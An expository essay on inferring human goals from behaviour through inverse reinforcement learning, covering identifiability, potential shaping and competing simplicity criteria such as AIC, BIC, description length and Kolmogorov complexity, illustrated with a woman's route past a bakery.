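# Which simplicity criterion should govern inferring human goals from behaviour

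## How a goal is inferred from behaviour

Goal inference means using a person's behaviour to work out what they are trying to achieve. Everyone does it daily, mostly without noticing. Psychologists study how people do it, economists infer goals from records of purchases and job choices, and computer scientists have been writing algorithms for it since around 2000. In all these cases, many different goals fit any stretch of behaviour equally well, so choosing one requires having preferred some goals to others before seeing the data. The usual advice is to prefer the simpler goal, but "simpler" has several precise meanings, which can lead to different goals being inferred from the same choices.

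Suppose a woman's direct walk home from work takes ten minutes, but she chooses a street that takes fifteen and runs past a bakery. She may like bread, enjoy the walk, want to avoid a neighbour on the direct street, or be following a habit she formed years ago. An observer who sees only which street she takes cannot tell which explanation is right, even by watching again tomorrow.

People do disagree in such cases, and what they already know influences their judgement. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed participants a map on which a character reaches a vegetarian café by a longer route that avoids a doughnut shop. Most participants who had seen the character go to the café before, and who knew that he was correctly informed, thought he was avoiding temptation. Others saw the same route without that background, on a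 map where a noodle shop along the way was closed. They tended to favour other explanations, for instance that he had set out for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

### States, policies and planners

In the formal model, a *state* is a full description of a situation, including where the woman stands, what time it is and whether the bakery is open. An *action* is something she can do there. Her *policy* is the rule for what she does in every state, including states nobody will ever see her in. A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each state, and she is assumed to seek a high total. The *planner* is the procedure, with its biases and limits, that turns her reward function into her policy.

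Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put these together in a Markov decision process without its reward. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. Theirs consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state, and a function T that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The reward function R, which the observer does not get to see, assigns every state and action a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy π, so that

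p(R) = π.

A *planner-reward pair* is any planner and reward function that together produce the observed policy. In the bakery case, bread, the walk and the neighbour are three different reward functions, and the same sensible planner can be paired with each. If a woman walks past the bakery out of habit, however, because she did so yesterday, her planner explains the behaviour and she may have any goal.

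Some goals are hard to express as a number for each step. "Pass the bakery before getting home" is a *task specification*, a rule that a whole course of action either satisfies or violates, which can't be judged from any single step. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one remedy, which is to include the history so far in the state. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) instead works directly with rewards that depend on history.

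Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defined the problem in 1998 as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in varied circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment. Russell and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also described an obstacle they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed for that reason.

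Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some differences between reward functions, such as their overall scale, never change which policy is best. The differences to worry about do change the best policy, but perhaps only in states where nobody has watched the person act.

### Bayes' rule for goals

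Bayes' rule keeps the observer's own contribution separate from that of the behaviour. Write D for the observed behaviour and R for a candidate goal. Then

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D).

P(R) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gives the goal before seeing any behaviour. P(D | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person with that goal would have behaved this way. Multiplying the two and dividing by P(D), which makes the probabilities of all candidate goals add up to one, gives the *posterior* P(R | D), the probability of the goal given the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir applied this rule to the problem in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

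Suppose an observer considers two goals, bread and the walk, with priors of 0.75 and 0.25, and estimates that the woman would take the long way on 80 evenings in 100 under either goal. One evening she takes it. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 for bread and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for the walk. Dividing each by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.75 and 0.25 again. A thousand more evenings like this would change nothing, because the equal likelihoods cancel. A second observer who began with the priors reversed could watch the same evenings and still be as confident of the walk as the first is of bread.

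Behaviour can distinguish goals well when its likelihood differs between them. Suppose the woman might have a third goal, getting home as fast as possible, and would then take the long way on only 20 evenings in 100. Each long walk divides the odds of this goal against bread by four, and ten in a row divide them by about a million. Behaviour could also help distinguish bread from the walk if the bakery closed for a holiday and a bread lover would then go the long way on 20 evenings in 100. If the woman still went that way, a single evening would change the first observer's odds from three to one in favour of bread to four to three in favour of the walk.

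That holds only if she knows about the holiday. In an essay on model errors in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses the same rule as a theory of how people infer one another's goals. In one experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through simple mazes and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. When the dot walked around a solid wall, its path fitted goals A and B about equally well until it had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap and the dot took the same path around it, the ratings for B dropped early, since a dot bound for B would have gone through the gap.

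Baker and colleagues also open their paper with an example of how the prior affects the inference. A woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. Under a prior that allows only one fixed goal, she must be acting erratically. If the prior allows goals to change, she may have changed her mind. If it allows errands on the way to a final goal, she may have just posted a letter. Baker and colleagues built a model on each prior, and in the maze experiment the model with changeable goals came closest to the participants' judgements.

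An observer can rely on a prior without using Bayes' rule. Ng and Russell's algorithm returns a single reward function and has no explicit prior. Yet Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the expert's optimal policy is fully known, the algorithm gives the same answer as choosing the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which makes rewards near zero the most likely in every state. They recommend such a prior for problems where most states matter little. For problems of reaching a destination, they suggest a prior that favours rewards at the extremes.

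### Noisy rationality

The figure of 80 evenings in 100 has to come from somewhere, and what supplies it is an assumption about the planner. The commonest is that people are *noisily rational*: they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. In symbols,

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b available in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. The number β sets how reliably she picks the better option.

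If the long way is worth 2 to the woman and the short way is worth 1, then at β = 1 she takes the long way with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. At β = 0 the probability is 0.5, and at β = 5 it is above 0.99. The 80 per cent used above corresponds to a gap in value of about 1.39 at β = 1.

Much of the formula's appeal is convenience, and Ramachandran and Amir say they chose it partly because it is easy to reason with. It also has merit because it gives every action some probability, so one odd evening cannot rule out a goal that explains all the other evenings.

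In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) describes two interpretations of the noise. Econometricians, who study such choices as dynamic discrete choice, assume that each option carries a small extra payoff that the person sees and the observer does not. On this interpretation, the woman may take the short way because it is raining, and she is choosing perfectly well. Much of machine learning instead models her as randomising, and Gleave and Toyer use the random part to represent mistakes. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two models give identical choice probabilities, so no record of her walks could show whether she errs on 27 evenings in 100 or on none.

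A more serious problem is that human errors are systematic. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Under noisy rationality, errors scatter a person's choices randomly around what they value, but the smoker errs in the same direction every day. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will therefore conclude that the smoker values smoking, and will still correctly predict that they will smoke tomorrow.

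A more careful observer would also treat the planner as unknown. The likelihood of a policy given a goal is then an average over planners, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this average is undefined without a prior over planners. Their main result is that an observer cannot infer both the planner and the goal from behaviour, even with a general preference for simplicity.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring goals

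Someone who only wants to know which street the woman will take tomorrow doesn't need to infer her goal and can just count how often she has taken each street. Computer scientists call the systematic version of this imitation learning, in which an algorithm learns the policy from examples of states and actions without assuming that the actions were good. There are two main reasons to infer the goal as well.

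One reason to infer goals is the need to act or predict in situations without precedent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom varied the rate much, so past records offer little evidence of what a lower rate would do. Economists therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated their choices under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

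The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to estimate travellers' preferences among routes, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts learning a reward with copying a policy, which stays tied to the conditions in which it was recorded. The paper also cautions that demonstrations from a single environment only partly determine the reward, so a reward learned there may not carry over to others.

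The other reason is to help people do better than they do. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that watches what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen to match. If the owner eats biscuits late at night and regrets it, a pantry that predicts perfectly will buy more biscuits. They call this an inversion problem, in which the real aim depends on a mental state that the data do not measure. Their everyday example is recommender systems, which predict clicks in the hope of finding preferences, even though people click mindlessly. The pantry's designer cannot just impose a healthy diet on everyone either. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, observe that people make mistakes but also want different things, and that respecting every choice does little about the mistakes.

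Bad predictions sometimes reveal that an inferred goal is wrong, but a wrong goal can also predict almost all of a person's behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. The hypothesis that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the actions correctly. A hypothesis with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of how the task leads to it could easily do worse at prediction.

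Suppose the bakery moves to the other side of town, and a friend wants to make the woman's evenings more pleasant. If she was after bread, the friend should give her the new address. If she liked the walk, she needs no help. If she was avoiding the neighbour, the bakery never mattered, and news that the neighbour has moved away would save her five minutes a day. Instead of picking one goal, the friend could weigh them all by their posterior probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir show that the best policy is then the one that is optimal for the average reward function. But this average depends on the prior, and because the goals fit her behaviour equally well, a thousand evenings of watching haven't changed their relative probabilities. The friend still has to decide which of these goals to favour, and justify that choice.

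## What behaviour leaves open even if the person plans perfectly

The friend who watches the woman walk home knows neither her goal nor her planner. Suppose the friend did know the planner and how the streets connect, and had watched long enough to be certain of the woman's policy. Many reward functions would still fit that policy. Computer scientists and econometricians have proved exactly which ones, which they have not done for the harder case of an unknown planner.

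### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Even if a woman always chooses the best route, her choices are consistent with a reward of zero everywhere, because every route is then optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and the zero reward is always among them.

Their condition takes discounting into account. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

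(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward of each state, P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R adds up the discounted rewards from each state onwards, so the condition requires that no other action would lead to a better total. A reward of zero in every state satisfies it trivially. If rewards can also depend on actions, so does a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

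The overall scale of the rewards makes no difference either, as mentioned earlier, and nor does adding the same amount to all of them.

A less obvious change moves reward from one step to another. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and replace the reward r for going from s to s′ by action a with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential shaping*. When the woman enters a state, she gains γ times its potential. When she leaves it one step later, she loses its full potential, but the extra step of discounting multiplies that loss by γ, so the gain and loss cancel. Only the potential of her starting state remains, and that is the same for every route. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities.

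Suppose there are three states (work, bakery and home) and γ = 0.9. The woman can walk straight home, or take the longer street to the bakery and then go home. Let the potentials be 1 at work, 5 at the bakery and 0 at home.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work to bakery | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 |
| Bakery to home | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −3 |
| Work to home | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
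| Staying at home | 0 | 0 |

Under the original reward, the long way is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the direct way 1. Under the shaped reward, they are worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 and 0. Both totals fall by 1, the potential assigned to her workplace, so the long way is still better by 0.8. But the rewards describe very different people, since the original describes a woman who enjoys what she gets at the bakery and the shaped one describes a woman who loves heading there and hates leaving.

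### What noisy choices add

A noisily rational woman reveals more about her goals than a perfect planner does, because she makes a mistake less often when she would lose more by it. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.8, she takes the long way on about 69 evenings in 100. If the bakery were worth 20 to her instead of 2, she would almost never go straight home. A perfect planner would take the long way every evening in both cases.

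Even so, potential shaping remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a noisily rational person who allows for her own future noise. The value of a state to her is V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)), a smoothed version of the value of its best action. They proved that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and for *any* choice of the function V, exactly one reward function produces that policy with those values:

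r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where E averages over the possible next states. It follows that two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping, averaged over next states in this way.

The proof starts by rearranging the formula for noisy rationality as log π(a | s) = β(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The policy therefore determines how far each action's value lies from V(s), but not V(s) itself. Substituting Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and solving for r gives the formula above.

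Cao and colleagues prove that a freely chosen V is the value function of the reward it produces. They take the difference between the true value function and V, and show that its largest value is at most γ times itself and its smallest at least γ times itself. Because γ is below 1, both must be zero, so the two functions are equal. If two reward functions have the same policy, subtracting one formula from the other cancels the logarithms and leaves a shaping term whose potential is the difference between the two value functions.

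Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. A town with 100 street corners and four directions at each has 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent probabilities, because the four at each corner add up to one. This leaves one number per corner, V, undetermined. Setting V to zero everywhere gives the reward (1/β) log π(a | s), which amounts to a goal of acting as she already acts. So this trivial goal is always a candidate, even when the planner is known.

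Later work extends the theorem to more cases without reducing the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a counterpart for the simpler planner introduced earlier, who chooses noisily now but expects to choose well later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves one for people who don't discount by a constant factor per step, in which shaping takes a modified form. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards are also unconstrained wherever the person never goes.

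### How econometricians choose a representative

Econometricians had the theorem first. As Kang recounts, Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that any two payoff functions that produce the same choice probabilities differ by a potential, given the same transitions and discount factor. The standard remedy, which goes back to John Rust's work in 1994, is to fix the reward of one *anchor action* in each state. In a model of when to replace a bus's engine, for example, the modeller might fix the payoff from replacing the engine and estimate the payoff from keeping it.

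The anchor settles everything else. Ratios of choice probabilities show how much better or worse each action is than the anchor. With the anchor's reward set to zero and β to 1, the values must satisfy

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(anchor | s),

where the average is over the states that the anchor action leads to. This equation has a single solution, and from V the formula above gives every reward.

Suppose the econometrician anchors the woman's direct walk, along with the only action available at the bakery and the only one at home. Her 69 per cent then implies a reward of 0.8 for turning into the longer street and 0 for everything else, as if she enjoyed the walk. Anchoring the longer street instead implies a reward of −0.8 for the direct walk, as if she were avoiding the neighbour. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it rules out no pattern of choices. That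 is right for describing her choices, but the two anchors imply very different reasons for them.

### What a second environment can settle

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity covers the zero reward and changes of units, and no experiment can remove it. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when two different goals produce the same behaviour in the observed environment. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which lies on one of several equally short paths. Moving the walls distinguishes these goals. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

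Amin and Singh also proved that if an experimenter could rearrange the world at will, the number of experiments needed to infer an agent's rewards would grow only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs, many pairs at a time. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. They concede that such control is unrealistic, but a single environment can provide very little information. In their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards between 0 and 10, they tried 1,300 ways of inferring rewards from one maze, and even the best had a worst error that averaged above 5.

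If a person is noisily rational, observing them in two environments can be enough to identify their reward function up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues proved this for environments that share the reward function but differ, in the right way, in their discount factors or transition probabilities. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when one shaping in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one.

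*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for the condition. With n states, the two environments' value functions contain 2n unknowns. Both environments must imply the same reward for each action in each state, which gives a system of linear equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of these equations are independent. In all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the system had the required 35 independent equations. When only the discount factor changes, the actions must lead to sufficiently different states.

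Suppose that, in the bakery example, the friend also observes the woman when she is much less patient, with γ = 0.4. Under the original reward, the long way is now worth 0.8 and the direct way 1, so the long way's advantage has fallen from 0.8 to −0.2. Because the advantage fell by 1 when γ fell by 0.5, the delayed reward for the step from the bakery must be 2 more than the reward for being at home. The direct walk must then be worth 1 more in itself than turning into the longer street. The shaped reward is ruled out because it predicts an advantage of 2.3. How much she likes being at work remains open, because none of her choices here affects it.

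Rolland and colleagues proved that if part of the state changes independently of what anyone does, as the weather does, the full reward can't be identified however many people are observed. The woman may love sunshine, but she walks home whatever the weather, and her route need not reveal that preference. Someone advising her on routes doesn't need to know it, but someone advising her on which city to live in does.

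These results assume that the goal stays the same while the surroundings change, which is easier to believe of one person over a few months than of two different people. A deadline can also provide this variation. Cao and colleagues show that if a person's reward is the same at every step up to a fixed end, an observer can identify it up to a constant from how her behaviour changes as the end approaches. For this to work, she must be able to reach every state, her actions must have varied enough effects, and the observer must know what the final state is worth to her.

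Another option is to allow fewer goals. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard model of a firm's investment with 400 states, in which changes in productivity are outside the firm's control, so the unrestricted reward was not identifiable even with more data. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), two environments were enough to determine the weights exactly. The result depends on how well those three quantities were chosen.

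### Carrying a reward somewhere new

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on where one uses the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if a person is noisily rational in the assumed way, every reward function that fits her policy ranks all policies in the same order, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. A friend recommending routes in the same town could therefore use any of these reward functions. If she is perfectly optimal instead, her behaviour shows which policy is best but, except in the smallest environments, doesn't determine how the others rank.

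The guarantee no longer holds in a new environment. The table shows how much better the long way is than the direct way under three rewards that fit the woman's original behaviour equally well. The third reward comes from anchoring the direct walk. In the last row, roadworks divert her straight home before she reaches the bakery on half of her long walks.

| Situation | Original | Shaped | Anchored |
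|---|---|---|---|
| As observed, γ = 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Less patient, γ = 0.4 | −0.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Roadworks, γ = 0.9 | −0.1 | 2.15 | 0.8 |

If the original reward is the true one, she should go straight home in both new situations, and a friend who relied on either of the other rewards would send her the wrong way.

The roadworks row is consistent with the theorem that shaping is safe under any transition probabilities, because its figures do not apply the shaping formula to the diverted walk. They assume instead that the reward for turning into the longer street is the same wherever the street leads. If the friend applied the formula to the diverted walk as well, that step would earn −1, and the shaped reward would again agree with the original. But the friend never saw the woman take a diverted walk, so he cannot infer its reward from her behaviour. Skalse and Abate treat this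 as a separate ambiguity, in which an action's reward can be redistributed among its possible next states as long as the average stays the same. New transition probabilities change that average, whereas a new discount factor stops the shaping terms from cancelling.

They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the worst possible *regret*, the value lost by following one reward when the other is true. Their strongest result is that if the transition probabilities change at all, even in a single state, some pairs of rewards that fitted the old behaviour are at the maximum distance. The same is true if the discount factor changes at all, provided that actions have some effect.

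This is possible because potentials can be any size. If γ falls only from 0.9 to 0.89, the gap under the original reward is 0.78, and a shaped reward adds 0.01 times the potential at the bakery. A potential of −100 makes the gap −0.22 and reverses the advice, but it also means the woman gets a reward of 102 for the step from the bakery to her home. An observer with reason to rule out such extreme rewards would be safe against small changes in γ, though not against large ones.

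The theorem concerns the worst case after observing one environment, and a reward inferred from behaviour can still predict behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with behaviour in two observed environments gives optimal behaviour in a third if and only if observing the person in the third would not rule out any more rewards. In their investment model, data from two environments with mild swings in productivity were enough to predict behaviour under swings at least 15 times as large, although the full reward was not identifiable.

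### What is left for simplicity to decide

When the planner is known, the theorems specify the whole class of goals that fit the behaviour, and a simplicity criterion only picks one member to represent it. Ng and Russell's rule, as Amin and Singh describe it, favours rewards that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin and that are zero in most states. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a normalisation that likewise leaves one reward per class. If the environment doesn't change, the choice among these criteria is a matter of convenience. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most methods use an arbitrary member of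 the class as if it were the true one, and they propose guarding against the worst member instead.

The criteria attribute different motives to the woman. Minimising the sum of squares gives rewards of about 0.22 for turning into the longer street, 0.20 for the step from the bakery, −0.22 for the direct walk and −0.20 for each step spent at home. Minimising the number of nonzero rewards produces a four-way tie, because her walks could be explained by a single reward of 0.8 for the longer street, −0.8 for the direct walk, 0.89 for the step from the bakery or −0.89 for being at home. The first three correspond to the walk, the neighbour and the bread, the explanations the friend could not tell apart to begin with. To choose among them, the friend would need evidence from outside these walks, such as how often people take a longer street for its own sake.

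## What "simpler" can mean, and how the criteria disagree

Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have defined many simplicity criteria besides minimising the sum of squares and minimising the number of nonzero rewards. Some measure the simplicity of a single hypothesis, such as one reward function. Others measure the simplicity of a model with adjustable parameters, or of a whole class of hypotheses, without ranking the individual hypotheses within it.

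### Counting kinds of things

The oldest approach is to count what a hypothesis posits. Philosophers usually count kinds of things rather than individual things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry. By that count, materialism is simpler than the view that mind and matter are separate kinds. The result depends on how one divides things into kinds, since a new particle made of known ones may or may not be a new kind. Goals raise the same difficulty, because a liking for rye bread and a liking for buns could be two desires or one.

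The entry distinguishes this count from a theory's elegance, meaning how few and concise its principles are. The two often conflict. Astronomers added a planet when they posited Neptune before anyone could see it, but this let them explain the orbits of the other planets without complicating the laws of motion.

Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, compares two theories of human motives. Psychological egoism holds that people ultimately want only their own benefit, while motivational pluralism holds that they also ultimately want the good of others. Egoism looks simpler because it posits one kind of ultimate desire instead of two. But to explain why people help each other, an egoist must also assume that helpers believe helping will benefit them, which a pluralist need not assume. Pluralism is therefore simpler if we count causal beliefs instead of desires.

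Psychologists disagree in a similar way about whether chimpanzees understand what others can see. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments in which chimpanzees learned to reach for food in ways the experimenter could not see. Sceptics say the animals only learned how the experimenter behaves, which requires no extra mental ability. Their opponents reply that the sceptics need a new explanation for each experiment, while one ability would explain them all.

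*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of parsimony: having few meaningful components, and being able to fit only a narrow range of possible data. Quantum electrodynamics has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex in the first sense and simple in the second. Most formal criteria are closer to the second meaning.

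### Counting adjustable parameters

A model such as "she takes the long way with probability p" has one adjustable parameter, p, which the observer sets to fit the behaviour. Extra parameters can only improve the best fit, so statisticians penalise each one. The two best-known scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), from 1973, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz proposed in 1978. *What is in the model?* (2025) gives them as

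AIC = −2ℓ + 2k

BIC = −2ℓ + k ln n,

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. The *log-likelihood* ℓ is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data when its parameters fit best. Lower scores are better.

An extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1, and lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than half of ln n, where n is the number of observations. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that BIC's penalty is larger when ln n exceeds 2, which means when there are at least eight observations. In that textbook's example, where the data come from a mixture of four groups, BIC selects four groups and AIC selects five.

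The scores also estimate different things. As Sober explains, AIC estimates how well the best-fitting version of a model will predict new data, while Schwarz derived BIC to estimate how well the model's versions fit the existing data on average.

### Averaging over the parameters

That average is the *marginal likelihood*. For a model M with parameters θ and data D, it is

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ.

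*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) defines the marginal likelihood as the probability of generating the data by drawing the parameters at random from their prior and then running the model. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, which leaves less for the one that occurred.

For a model with one parameter, the marginal likelihood is roughly the probability of the data at the best fit, multiplied by the width of the posterior and divided by the width of the prior. This ratio of widths is the *Occam factor*. If the prior ranges from 0 to 1 and the data narrow the parameter to a range of 0.1, the factor is about a tenth. If the data don't constrain a parameter, its posterior is as wide as its prior, so the marginal likelihood doesn't penalise it, whereas AIC and BIC penalise it in full.

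The drawback of this approach is that the result depends strongly on the prior. According to *Bayesian inference* (2024), marginal likelihoods are roughly inversely proportional to the ranges that the priors allow. Doubling the range of an already wide prior barely changes the parameter estimate but halves the model's marginal likelihood.

### Measuring the length of a description

Another approach is to imagine sending the data to someone else in as few bits as possible. In a *two-part code*, the sender first states a hypothesis H and then states the data with its help. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

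L(H) + L(D | H),

where L is a length in bits. A vague hypothesis takes few bits to state but leaves most of the work to the second part, and a hypothesis that lists every choice the person made does the reverse. An efficient code gives an outcome of probability P a length of −log₂ P bits. Choosing a code for hypotheses therefore amounts to choosing a prior, in which each extra bit halves the probability.

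Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016), in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions*, point out that such codes involve arbitrary choices. Both that paper and Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describe an alternative, the *normalised maximum likelihood*. It divides the probability of the data at the model's best fit by the sum of the same quantity over every data set that could have occurred. A model that could have fitted almost any data has a large sum and so a long code.

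Kolmogorov complexity extends the idea to anything a computer can output. In a fixed programming language L,

K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program in L that outputs x.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of planner-reward pairs by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates them. This criterion can reverse a ranking based on the number of nonzero rewards. In a town with 100 street corners, a rule that subtracts one point for every block between a corner and the bakery gives almost every corner a nonzero reward, but a short program can compute them all. A rule that assigns arbitrary rewards to twenty arbitrary corners has fewer nonzero rewards but needs a longer program, because the program has to list each corner and its reward.

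No algorithm can compute K in general. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) presents Levin complexity as a computable counterpart. It adds a charge for running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p, x) over all programs p that output x,

where |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to output x. Doubling the running time costs one bit.

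Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* also favours what a computer can produce quickly. It is defined by a procedure that, in phase i, runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length, so short programs start earlier and run for longer. An output gets more probability the earlier it appears and the shorter its program is. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives Kt as the matching measure of simplicity. But Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that, up to a constant factor, a program that takes time t contributes 2^(−2|p|) / t to the speed prior, which counts length twice. They proposed a variant in which each program contributes 2^(−|p|) / t, in line with Kt.

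The difference can change which hypothesis counts as simpler. Suppose the best program for one hypothesis is 100 bits long and runs for 2³⁰ steps (about a billion), while the best program for another is 120 bits long and runs for 32 steps.

| Measure | 100 bits, slow | 120 bits, fast | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | 100 | 120 | Slow |
| Levin complexity | 130 | 125 | Fast |
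| Weight in the speed prior | 2⁻²³⁰ | 2⁻²⁴⁵ | Slow |
| Weight in the variant | 2⁻¹³⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁵ | Fast |

Armstrong and Mindermann also define a measure that penalizes slow programs more heavily by adding the running time itself instead of its logarithm. Under this measure, the slow program scores about a billion and the fast one scores 152.

Running time matters because a goal that is short to state can take very long to pursue. "Win at chess", combined with a planner that searches every possible continuation, makes a short program that would never finish in practice. A real player's rules of thumb take more bits to write down but far fewer steps to apply.

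### Measuring the richness of a class

The *VC dimension*, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, applies to a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns yes or no to every situation. A set of m situations has 2^m possible assignments. The class *shatters* the set if it contains a hypothesis for each of these assignments. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

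The class of rules of the form "she takes the long way if the temperature is above x degrees" has a VC dimension of 1. For any single day, x can be chosen to give either answer. For two days at different temperatures, no choice of x sends her the long way on the colder day only.

This rule has one parameter and a VC dimension of 1, but the two numbers can differ greatly. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the standard example, the class of hypotheses that answer yes wherever sin(αx) is above zero. The class has one parameter, α, but its VC dimension is infinite, because for any n there are n points on which some choice of α produces each possible pattern of answers.

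VC dimension measures the richness of a whole class of hypotheses, not the complexity of each one, so a class of three very intricate rules still has a low VC dimension. Sterkenburg (2023) adds that rewriting the hypotheses in another notation leaves the VC dimension unchanged, because it depends only on which patterns of answers the class covers. A parameter count, by contrast, can change with the notation. One could store the probabilities 0.60 and 0.45 in the single number 0.6405 by alternating their digits, and then claim to have one parameter. The derivations of AIC and BIC exclude such tricks by assuming that predictions vary smoothly with the parameters, but the formulas themselves do not exclude them.

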